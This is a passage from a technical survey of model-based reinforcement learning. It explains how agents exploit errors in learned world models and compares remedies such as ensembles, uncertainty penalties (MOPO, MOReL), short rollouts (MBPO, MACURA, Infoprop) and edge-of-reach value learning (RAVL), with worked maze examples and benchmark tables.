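To separate serious inversions from negligible ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is better by more than ε in reality while another is better by more than ε in the model. The model's errors on these two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them is larger than ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit keeps every error at or below ε, no such pair exists. Setting their limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon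 gives the *safe horizon*:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with a worst-case error of 0.01 is safe for an effective horizon of 11 steps. Extending that horizon about tenfold, to 101 steps, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001.

That relation between accuracy and safe horizon depends on keeping the tolerance at 1. Since the largest possible return equals the effective horizon, a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest return at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the designer instead accepts inversions of up to 10% of the largest return, the same calculation gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

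| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance of 10% of the largest return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

Beyond the safe horizon, some pairs of models have inversions larger than the tolerance. In the paper's example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and another gives no reward and has no exit. In reality, action A keeps the agent in the rewarding state, while action B moves it to the other state with probability δ at each step. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. With δ = 0.01 and h = 10, the true return is 10 for always choosing A and 9.17 for always choosing B, but the model predicts 9.17 for A and 10 for B.

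Most errors are not arranged this harmfully. The paper also compares the guarantee with the inversions that actually occur in some three-state problems at γ = 0.9, using policies that differ in a single probability.

| Model | Worst-case error δ | Largest actual inversion | Largest inversion the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the policies correctly | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| First exploitable model | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
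| Second exploitable model | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The exploitable model with the smaller worst-case error had an inversion more than six times as large. These models came from a computer search, so they provide little evidence about typical models, but they show that a model with a lower δ isn't necessarily safer.

### One wrong transition

The main weakness of the safe horizon is that δ is a maximum. The maze simulator has only one wrong transition, but that one is completely wrong, so δ = 1. The formula then gives a safe horizon of 1 + ε, the same as for a simulator that is wrong about every move.

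Even with that guarantee, the robot still gets stuck at the wall. A tolerance of 0.3 gives a safe horizon of 1.3 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.23. The shortcut's predicted return is then only 0.23³, or about 0.012, so no inversion can exceed 0.3. But the shortcut still ranks first in the simulator, so the robot takes it.

Improving a model may not change the guarantee either. In *RENEW*'s experiments, learned models of mazes predicted 84–88% of transitions correctly before a repair based on comparisons of simulated rollouts, and 94–97% after it. The repair removed more than half of the errors, but δ stays close to 1 as long as a model confidently predicts even one wrong square. A designer also can't measure δ from recorded data, because the worst error may be in a state that the data don't include.

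The maximum also counts errors that don't affect planning. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is a poor copy of what the agent sees, but it predicts the return of every policy correctly.

They recommend weighting each error by how often the relevant policies visit that state and take that action. The simulation lemma has a version with these weights:

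|real return − predicted return| ≤ γh × Σ (visits to s, a) × (error at s, a)

Here, "visits" means the expected number of visits in the real environment, discounted like rewards. The sum is zero for the corridor policy, which never uses the faulty transition, so its predicted return is exactly right. It is large for the wall policy because the robot keeps pushing against the same spot.

It is difficult to use this formula to approve a model before training, because the weights depend on the policy that training will produce. If a designer takes the weights from an older policy that never went near the wall, the weighted error is zero, but the new policy can still learn to exploit the hole. According to *RENEW*, exploitation in practice occurs mostly where the model is uncertain because it has little data. A designer can estimate that uncertainty without knowing the final policy.

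## Ensembles and penalties for uncertain predictions

One way to estimate that uncertainty is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same data and compare their predictions. The models agree where recorded transitions are plentiful, because they all have to fit the same data. Their predictions usually differ where there are no transitions to constrain them.

An agent can train or plan with the whole ensemble, so that an error in one model gains it little reward. Designers can also lower the reward where the models disagree, which steers training away from those situations. These penalties matter most in offline learning, where no new data will correct the models.

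### Building an ensemble

The members have to differ, or they would all make the same predictions. Kurutach and colleagues start each network from different random weights and feed it the same data in a different order. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) also give each network its own dataset in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, the paper that introduced PETS. They draw N transitions at random from the N recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw. The resulting dataset, called a bootstrap sample, contains about 63% of the original transitions, some more than once.

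Each PETS network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state. For one such number, s′, training minimises the average of

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term is large when the network predicts a small variance and its mean is far from the outcome. The second term grows with the variance, so the network can't keep the loss low by always predicting a large one. If the outcome varies by chance, the loss is lowest on average when σ² equals the actual variance around the mean.

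An ensemble of such networks gives two measures of uncertainty. *WIMLE* (2026), which trains agents on data from an ensemble of world models, writes the total as

total variance = variance of the members' means + average of the members' variances

The first part reflects a lack of data and is the *epistemic* uncertainty. The second part is the *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose five members predict how many centimetres a wheeled robot will travel in one step:

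| Floor | Members' means | Standard deviation each member predicts | Standard deviation of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, often visited | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gravel, often visited | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Carpet, never visited | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The robot's movement on gravel is hard to predict, but the model has the right amount of randomness, so it gives the right average return. The designer has reason to distrust the model only on carpet. The 0.5 in that row is unreliable because, as Chua and colleagues warn, a network's predicted variance can take any value on inputs unlike its training data.

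### Training and planning with all the members

ME-TRPO, the algorithm of Kurutach and colleagues, picks a member of the ensemble at random to predict each step of a simulated rollout. After every five policy updates, it also runs the new policy in each member separately. Training continues as long as more than 70% of the members predict an improvement. If the share stays at or below that level for 25 updates, the agent goes back to the real environment for more data.

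Suppose one ensemble member in five wrongly predicts a hole in the maze wall. Choosing a member at random for each step doesn't remove this exploit, because a robot that bumps into the wall stays where it is and can try again. It gets through after five attempts on average, and its predicted return is 0.52, more than the corridor's 0.314. The separate test does rule out the shortcut, because only one member in five predicts that it beats the corridor, far short of the required 70%.

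Kurutach and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated bodies in MuJoCo. With a single model, the swimmer's predicted return rose during policy training while its real return fell. Ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 models did progressively better than one, especially on HalfCheetah and a four-legged "ant". With about a hundredth of the data, the algorithm matched the best model-free methods of the time, which learn without a dynamics model.

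Averaging the members' predictions did not prevent overfitting, because the average is itself a single fixed model that a search can exploit. Keeping the same member for a whole rollout would work in the maze, where it would cut the shortcut's average return to 0.15, but in the experiments it allowed more overfitting than switching members at every step.

PETS uses its ensemble to plan, and replans after every action. For each candidate sequence of actions, it makes 20 copies of the current state and moves each copy forward with one of the ensemble's five members, drawing every next state from that member's predicted distribution. It scores the sequence by the average reward over all the copies. The planner then samples new candidates close to the best ones and scores them the same way.

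On HalfCheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as much data as one leading model-free algorithm and 1/125 as much as another. Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on each task. Ensembles that predicted variances did best on every task except cart-pole, followed by a single network that predicted a variance, an ensemble that predicted only means, and a single network that predicted only a mean. The differences between the middle two were small, so much of the advantage over an ordinary network came from predicting the variance, which a single network can do.

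Neither method penalizes disagreement between ensemble members. In PETS, when one member greatly overrates a plan, a fifth of that error remains in the plan's average score. This can help in online learning, because the agent tries the plan and records what really happens.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed a penalty for offline learning. The agent trains in the learned model with the reward

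r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that action in that state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their justification starts from an exact formula for the error in a policy's predicted return:

predicted return − real return = γ × Σ (visits in the model) × G(s, a)

G is the difference between the returns that the policy would collect in the real environment from the place where the model sends the agent and from the place where the agent would really go. In the maze, the only wrong transition is the move into the wall. Suppose it is the third move of the shortcut. The model puts the robot beyond the wall, one move from the exit, where the return is 1. The real robot stays stuck and its return is 0, so G is 1. The third move has a weight of 0.9², and multiplying by γ gives 0.9³ = 0.729, which is the return that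 the simulator wrongly predicted.

The visits in this formula take place in the model, so a designer can count them without running the policy in the real environment. G is still unknown, but as in the simulation lemma, with rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most h times the probability that the model puts on wrong next states. If u is at least as large as that probability everywhere and λ = γh, no policy's penalised return is higher than its real return, even if the policy exploits errors in the model.

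Yu and colleagues also prove that the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate:

real return of the trained policy ≥ real return of π − 2λ × (total uncertainty that π meets in the model)

This holds for every policy π. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λ times its uncertainty about π, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If π is the policy that collected the data, this uncertainty should be small, so the trained policy should perform at most slightly worse than π.

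### The penalty in the maze

Suppose the maze robot learns from the logs of an older controller that often used the corridor and never ran into the faulty wall. Four of the ensemble's five members predict that a move east goes through the wall, and one predicts that the robot stays put. If the simulated rollout follows the majority, the shortcut still works in the model. If going through the wall counts as 1 and staying put as 0, the standard deviation of the five predictions is 0.4. Assume the standard deviation is 0.01 for every other move on either route.

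The discounted penalties total 0.35λ for the shortcut and 0.07λ for the corridor. The robot can also stay at the start by bumping into a wall. The logs cover this move thoroughly, so it has no penalty, and it brings no reward.

| λ | Shortcut | Corridor | Staying at the start | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.314 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.242 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.170 | 0 | Corridor |
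| 5 | −1.022 | −0.045 | 0 | Staying at the start |

The penalty corrects the wrong choice when λ is between about 1.5 and 4.4. If λ is smaller, the shortcut still ranks first, and if it is larger, the penalty for slight uncertainty along the corridor exceeds the value of the exit. A designer can't work out this range from the logs, because that would require already knowing that the shortcut was false.

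### What MOPO actually measures

MOPO's guarantee requires an error estimate u that is never smaller than the model's error, and nobody can compute one from recorded data alone. MOPO instead uses the largest standard deviation that any member of its ensemble predicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. The largest standard deviation also doesn't measure disagreement between members, since each member's predicted standard deviation is its estimate of the environment's randomness.

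The heuristic nevertheless worked well in the hardest tests. One test used recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run, but changed the reward so that it also had to jump. Another used recordings of the ant running straight ahead, but rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees.

| Penalty | Return, HalfCheetah jumping | Return, ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 |
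| Disagreement between members | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| The model's true error | 3,819 | – |
| None | −981 | 19 |
| Best episode in the recordings | 1,809 | 2,312 |

The ant result is clearer, because the unpenalised returns for jumping had a standard deviation of 5,625 across the six training runs. MBPO, the very similar unpenalised algorithm from *When to Trust Your Model* that MOPO builds on, averaged 2,971 on the jumping task. On the ant task, MBPO also scored below 20. On an ordinary HalfCheetah dataset with the original reward, the penalty made no difference to the average return.

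The heuristic may work partly because these simulated environments contain no randomness, so any variance a network predicts must reflect its failure to fit the data. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, describes this effect in ensembles. When all the members share a systematic error, the ensemble counts that error as noise, which makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic estimate too low. A penalty based on predicted variance can catch some errors of this kind that disagreement between members misses, but only where the network had data to fit.

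### Ending the rollout

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month as MOPO, uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the agent goes to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty of κ at every step.

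In the maze, when two members disagree about the wall, their predictions are a whole square apart, so a suitable threshold sends the shortcut to HALT. With κ = 1, the shortcut's return is −7.29. The corridor keeps its full return of 0.314 because disagreements below the threshold carry no penalty. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their gradual penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the two methods share so much that researchers can combine their parts in one framework.

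When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in a learned model without HALT, performance often fell sharply after a few hundred updates. With HALT, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model was never far above the real return. MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37 on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The comparison favors MOReL because its results come from a newer version of the collection with better data.

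### Good behaviour that the data do not cover

Suppose the spot where the robot would hit the wall is really an open door that the older controller never used. The logs are the same, so the members disagree in the same way, and both methods forbid a route that would have worked. The loss depends on how soon good behaviour leaves the data. Apart from errors in the familiar region, Kidambi and colleagues limit it to

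2h × E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the best policy first does something unfamiliar, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy leaves the familiar region after 10 steps, the limit is 181, which is almost no guarantee. If it does so after 500 steps, the limit is 1.3.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case, so the limit comes from the data rather than the penalty. Their simulated ant reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy.

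Yu and colleagues found a similar limit when they rewarded their ant for turning further from its recorded direction. At 45 degrees it scored 2,571, somewhat less than the best recorded episode for that reward. At 60 degrees it scored 841, against 1,954 for the best recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it scored −503.

### Members that agree and are wrong

All five members may have the same gap in the maze wall, as with the two models in cross-validation. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and no value of λ helps. Different starting weights don't rule this out, because the members share the data, architecture and training method, and so tend to extend patterns in the same way.

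*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks trained to imitate a detailed simulation of a car's bumper beam in a crash. Their average prediction was off by only 2.9%. In one test, nine of them made almost identical predictions with the same error, so the true curve lay inside the ensemble's range only 5% of the time. In three other tests, poor predictions from the tenth network, which had trained badly, widened the range enough to include the true curve about two thirds of the time.

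Agreement is even harder to interpret in models that compress each observation before predicting what comes next. The ensemble members all predict within the same compressed representation, so they can't disagree about anything the compression discarded. But *Biased Dreams* (2026) observes that researchers usually take agreement between predictions of the compressed state as evidence that the model matches the real environment.

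Some ensembles also share most of their parameters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a published world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its five members are separate output layers on one common network, so each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Even one step ahead, the squared prediction error was 174 times what the ensemble's spread implied, so the typical error was about 13 times as large as implied.

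An ensemble is *calibrated* if its predicted ranges contain the true outcome as often as they should. Training five separate networks improved calibration by a factor of 2.0 at 100 steps, but the predictions were still far too confident. The published model's rollout method caused more of the overconfidence. It averaged the five predictions after every step and fed the average back to every member, so their differences could not build up. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share of true outcomes inside the predicted range at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

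### Ranking errors and measuring their size

An ensemble may correctly identify which of two predictions is riskier while badly underestimating both errors, as the title of *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a paper on the same robot world model, suggests. If the ensemble's spread is 13 times too small everywhere, multiplying the penalty weight λ by 13 fully corrects for it, but no single λ can do so if the factor varies between states.

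Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well estimated uncertainty ranks a model's errors when policies are exploiting the model. They trained policies without any penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones. They put the simulated states and actions into MuJoCo to see what would really have happened. For comparison, they measured the models' errors on recordings of other policies. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

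| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last measure combines disagreement with predicted randomness and did slightly better than the other two. In HalfCheetah, but not in Hopper (a one-legged body), all three became less reliable on the exploiting policies, which are the ones the penalty is meant to stop. Two more elaborate measures hardly tracked the error in HalfCheetah.

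*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a much steeper decline in a different kind of model. Disagreement among five models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error on behaviour like that of the task's own policy, but only 0.03 on random behaviour. An unpenalised search can easily reach behaviour where disagreement no longer predicts error.

### Choosing λ without real trials

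Yu and colleagues mostly tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 on each dataset and reported the better final performance. This comparison requires running the policies in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. It also missed large gains. On a Hopper dataset that includes expert behaviour, MOPO scored 24, while copying the recorded actions scored 112 and MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it.

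Lu and colleagues tuned MOPO and raised its score on that dataset to 106. They kept the same uncertainty measure but increased λ to 39, ran much longer simulated rollouts and used more models. Tuning separately for each of 12 datasets raised the average score from 34 to 65. The best values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. Some of that range comes from switching between uncertainty measures with different units, but even when the measure was the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, the best λ was 0.99 on one dataset and 37 on another.

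The tuning procedure scored each setting by how well the resulting policy performed in the real task. Lu and colleagues call it unrealistic to tune λ for each environment, so they also tested a single setting on all 12 datasets. With this setting, the algorithm adjusted λ during training to meet a fixed constraint. The average score was 49, roughly halfway between the untuned and tuned results. This is probably the fairest indication of what a penalty can achieve without real trials, although they used earlier tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper to help choose the setting.

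### Attempts at better estimates

*UNIQ* (2026) addresses the problem of scale with *conformal calibration*. In the simplest version of this method, the designer compares the ensemble's spread with its errors on held-out data and finds the multiplier that makes the spread cover, say, 90% of those errors. This puts the spreads from different tasks on a common scale, which should make λ easier to reuse across tasks. UNIQ applies the method to estimates of future return rather than to a dynamics model. The multiplier is reliable only for data like the held-out data, so it can't correct the spread at a wall that no recorded move touched.

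Other researchers use the uncertainty differently. *WIMLE* gives uncertain simulated transitions less weight in training without changing their rewards. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 models separately, runs simulated rollouts in a smaller group drawn from them, and assigns each model a probability that it can revise. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) also builds uncertainty about the transitions into the training objective, on the grounds that penalties for individual predictions often hurt performance when they are based on wrong estimates. A more cautious option is to judge a policy by the ensemble member that gives it the lowest return.

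None of these methods makes the models disagree where they all share an error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* therefore combines disagreement with a score for how close a situation is to the training data, and the combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone. In the maze, such a score could flag the move into the wall even if all five models agreed. It would also penalize correct predictions far from the data. Lu and colleagues found that models do make such predictions, and suspect that these account for much of the success of learning in a model.

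## Short model rollouts

In a long rollout, a learned model's errors build up and carry the agent away from the training data. A designer can limit these errors by starting each rollout from a state the agent visited in the real environment and stopping after a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced the best-known version, MBPO (model-based policy optimization). Many offline methods, including MOPO, build on it.

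### How MBPO works

MBPO learns online, in a repeating cycle:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real transitions so far. Each network predicts a mean and a variance, as in PETS.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random and run the current policy in the model for k steps from each. A randomly chosen member of the ensemble predicts each step.
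4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions, using a standard model-free algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the agent has taken 1,000 real steps, then return to step 1.

Earlier methods such as ME-TRPO started their rollouts at the beginning of the task. The model then had to stay accurate for the whole episode, and researchers often shortened the standard tasks to make this possible. MBPO can use full-length tasks because its stored states come from every part of an episode.

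### When the bound favours using a model

*When to Trust Your Model* also derives a limit on how much return this procedure can lose. Let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, in any state, since it collected the data. Let ε_m be the probability that the model puts on wrong outcomes, averaged over the states that the old policy visited. If rewards are at most 1 and h is the effective horizon, the bound simplifies to

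real return ≥ branched return − 2[γᵏh²ε_π + 2hε_π + kh(ε_m + 2ε_π)]

The branched return is the return of an agent that follows the old policy in the real environment up to some point, then the new policy in the model for k steps. The term γᵏh²ε_π accounts for the error from starting in states that the old policy visited and the new one might not. It shrinks as k grows, because the new policy then controls more of the rollout. The last term accounts for the error from relying on the model, and it grows in proportion to k. It contains an extra 2ε_π because ε_m measures the model's error only on the old policy's data, and the proof allows for the model to get worse as the policy changes.

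One more simulated step lowers the first term by γᵏhε_π and raises the last term by h(ε_m + 2ε_π). The increase is at least twice the reduction, even if the model makes no errors on the old policy's data. The guarantee is therefore strongest at k = 0, where the agent doesn't use the model.

"When to Trust Your Model" trained models on one policy's data and measured their errors on later policies. The errors grew as the policies moved away from the original, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error on the new policy, the part of the bound that depends on the rollout length k becomes γᵏh²ε_π + khε_m′. Another step improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m′ is half of ε_π, 11 steps if it is nine tenths, and zero if the two are equal.

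The formula justifies using a model but is too sensitive to use for setting the rollout length k, and the researchers chose k separately for each task. Measuring ε_m′ also requires real transitions from the new policy, which an offline learner can't collect.

### MBPO's results and its test for exploitation

In 2019, MBPO matched the final performance of the best model-free algorithms on MuJoCo tasks with much less data. With MBPO, the simulated ant needed 300,000 real steps to reach the return that SAC reached after 3 million. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual when it made a similarly high number of updates per real step without model-generated data, so most of the gain came from the model.

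On Hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 between 20,000 and 100,000 real steps, but keeping k at 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse policies, although the researchers judged the model accurate enough for that length. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

The researchers also tested for model exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real environment. The returns from the two were highly correlated. Across all tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the rollouts are short enough.

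This is good evidence that exploitation was not a serious problem in those runs, but it doesn't show that short rollouts were the reason, because MBPO also used an ensemble and kept refitting it to new data. In Yu and colleagues' offline ant test, where MBPO got no new data, it failed almost completely.

### What a short rollout cuts off

Short rollouts limit exploits that need many steps to build up. Suppose an error in the model adds 1% to a robot's speed at every step. After 500 simulated steps, the robot is moving at 145 times its starting speed. After five steps it is only 5% faster, and the next rollout starts from a speed the real robot has reached.

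Short rollouts do not prevent an exploit that yields its reward within k steps. If the stored states include the square in front of the maze's faulty wall, a two-move rollout from there reaches the exit and collects the full reward.

A rollout of one move ends behind the wall, before the exit, but the shortcut can still win. MBPO doesn't ignore the rewards that come after a rollout ends. SAC trains a second network, called a *value function* or *critic*, to estimate the return that the policy will collect from a given state and action onwards. For every stored transition, training moves this estimate, Q(s, a), towards

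r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose the corridor also leads through the square behind the wall, one move from the exit. The critic correctly learns that this square is worth 1. A single simulated move through the wall then makes the square in front of it worth 0.9, and two ordinary moves carry that value back to the start, which becomes worth 0.9³ = 0.729. This is the same false return that the robot found with full-length rollouts. Short rollouts therefore protect against errors that accumulate, but an agent can still exploit a single wrong transition if it leads to a valuable state.

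### Relying on the critic in DreamerV3

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that depends heavily on its critic. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a staged curriculum. Its world model compresses each observation and predicts the compressed states that follow. The policy trains on simulated 16-step rollouts that start from recorded observations.

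The program calculates the return of such a rollout backwards from its end:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here vₜ is the critic's estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the model predicts that the episode ends and 1 otherwise. λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much weight simulated rewards further ahead get relative to the critic's estimate. At the last step no simulated rewards remain, so the return is the critic's estimate.

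DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so most of the rewards that matter to the policy come after the 16-step rollout ends. If the reward were the same at every step, more than 95% of the calculated return would come from the critic. An error in the critic could then mislead the policy even if the model predicted all 16 steps perfectly.

Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded trajectories, at 0.3 times the weight of simulated ones, to improve its estimates where rewards are hard to predict. This adds real rewards to the critic's targets, which still include returns from simulated rollouts.

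### Stopping where the model is unsure

A fixed k treats the model as equally reliable everywhere. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead let each rollout continue until the ensemble disagrees too much. Their algorithm, MACURA, keeps most of MBPO but changes how it generates rollouts:

1. Start many rollouts from stored real states and predict one step in each.
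2. Measure how much the ensemble members' predictions differ, comparing both their means and their variances.
3. Find the level of disagreement that 95% of these first steps stay below. Average this level over all rounds of training so far and multiply it by a constant, ξ, to get the threshold.
4. Continue each rollout while its disagreement stays below the threshold, up to 10 steps. Discard the step that crosses the threshold.

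MACURA also makes fewer policy updates when its rollouts are short and produce less data. On most of the MuJoCo tasks tested, it learned faster and reached higher returns than MBPO, and it often beat SAC's final performance. Part of the advantage came from exploration, because MACURA added noise to its actions in the real environment while MBPO, in the main comparison, did not. Without that noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the humanoid task.

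The constant ξ still needs tuning for each task. When it was too high, the policy exploited the model and learning became unstable. Learning also became unstable when ξ was too low, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that very short rollouts gave the critic too narrow a range of data, so it overfitted.

MACURA checks each step separately, so small uncertainties can add up over ten predictions without stopping the rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces its successor, Infoprop. This method estimates how much of the variation in the predictions comes from the ensemble's disagreement and removes its effect, so that the simulated states spread out about as much as real ones. It then stops a rollout if one step is too uncertain or if the total uncertainty since the start passes a second threshold.

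Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps and matched or beat MACURA on several tasks. Its rollouts were longer on average in every environment except the ant. Learning was unstable on the humanoid, and the researchers again think an overfitted critic was probably the cause. Their method assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is about right wherever a rollout continues, so it can't detect an error that all the members share.

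*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) applies the same idea to training the world model itself, which learns from its own multi-step predictions. When the uncertainty passes a threshold, the program stops predicting and trains the model on the steps so far, with a minimum of four.

### States at the edge of reach

When a rollout ends, the critic has to estimate the value of the last state, and with offline data that estimate can be badly wrong. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step k of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

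Suppose the recorded data cover squares 1 to 5 of a long corridor, the model is perfect, and every rollout lasts three moves. A rollout from square 5 can reach square 8 but ends there, so the program stores transitions into square 8 and none out of it. The critic's estimate for square 8 helps set the values of other squares, but no stored transition corrects that estimate.

If that estimate happens to start at 5, square 7 gets a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, square 6 gets 4.05 and square 5 gets about 3.6, although no real return in the maze can exceed 1. The policy learns to head for square 8. Because one network estimates all the values, raising those of nearby squares can also raise the estimate for square 8, which then raises the others again.

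Sims and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving offline methods a perfect model. They kept the usual short rollouts from recorded states but replaced the learned dynamics with the true ones. The uncertainty penalties then fell to zero, so all the methods that differ only in those penalties became the same algorithm. The table gives average scores over three datasets for each simulated body. MOBILE was a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and RAVL is the researchers' proposed remedy.

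| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 85 | 76 | 85 | 88 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 | 101 | 103 |
| Walker2d (two-legged) | 98 | 8 | 95 | 97 |

The paper says existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics, which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. But on Walker2d, scores fell by more than 90% on every dataset, and model error cannot be the reason because the true dynamics have no model error.

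The researchers identified the cause in a simpler experiment, in which the agent moved a point around a plane from a start inside a small square. The agent trained with the true dynamics, but on rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the critic's estimates grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, the agent learned the task, although this changed the values of only 0.4% of the states used in training.

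RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains an ensemble of critics and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

The critics give similar values to states on which they are well trained and different values to edge-of-reach states. If three critics value square 8 at 5, 0.4 and −2, the update uses the lowest value, −2, and so doesn't push the policy toward that square. RAVL doesn't need an estimate of the model's uncertainty, so it still works when the model is perfect.

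### Model error or value error

These results cast doubt on the explanation given in the papers that introduced MOPO and similar methods, which is that penalties help offline agents by reducing exploitation of model errors. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalties mostly worked by accident, because a model is usually most uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. They found that the penalties were correlated with disagreement among RAVL's critics.

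They also examined the simulated rewards in unpenalised training with a learned model. These rewards would have had to be around 100 million for model errors to explain the critic's enormous estimates, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. This is strong evidence that the critic itself caused the enormous estimates in those runs, so a poor result from an unpenalised offline agent doesn't by itself show that the agent exploited its model.

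However, model exploitation doesn't depend on a critic. Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom agent exploited its learned model even though its training used no value function. Sims and colleagues accept that model errors are a separate problem, and that these errors may matter more in other tasks because the models for their benchmark tasks are very accurate.

Edge-of-reach states should be less of a problem in online learning. An agent that overrates such a state will try to go there, and the states it visits on the way become starting points for new rollouts. This may partly explain why MBPO worked well online and badly offline.

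### Making rollouts longer again

If the critic is the main source of error, longer rollouts may help. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show that the error in the starting state's value is at most

δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₖ₋₁ + γᵏε

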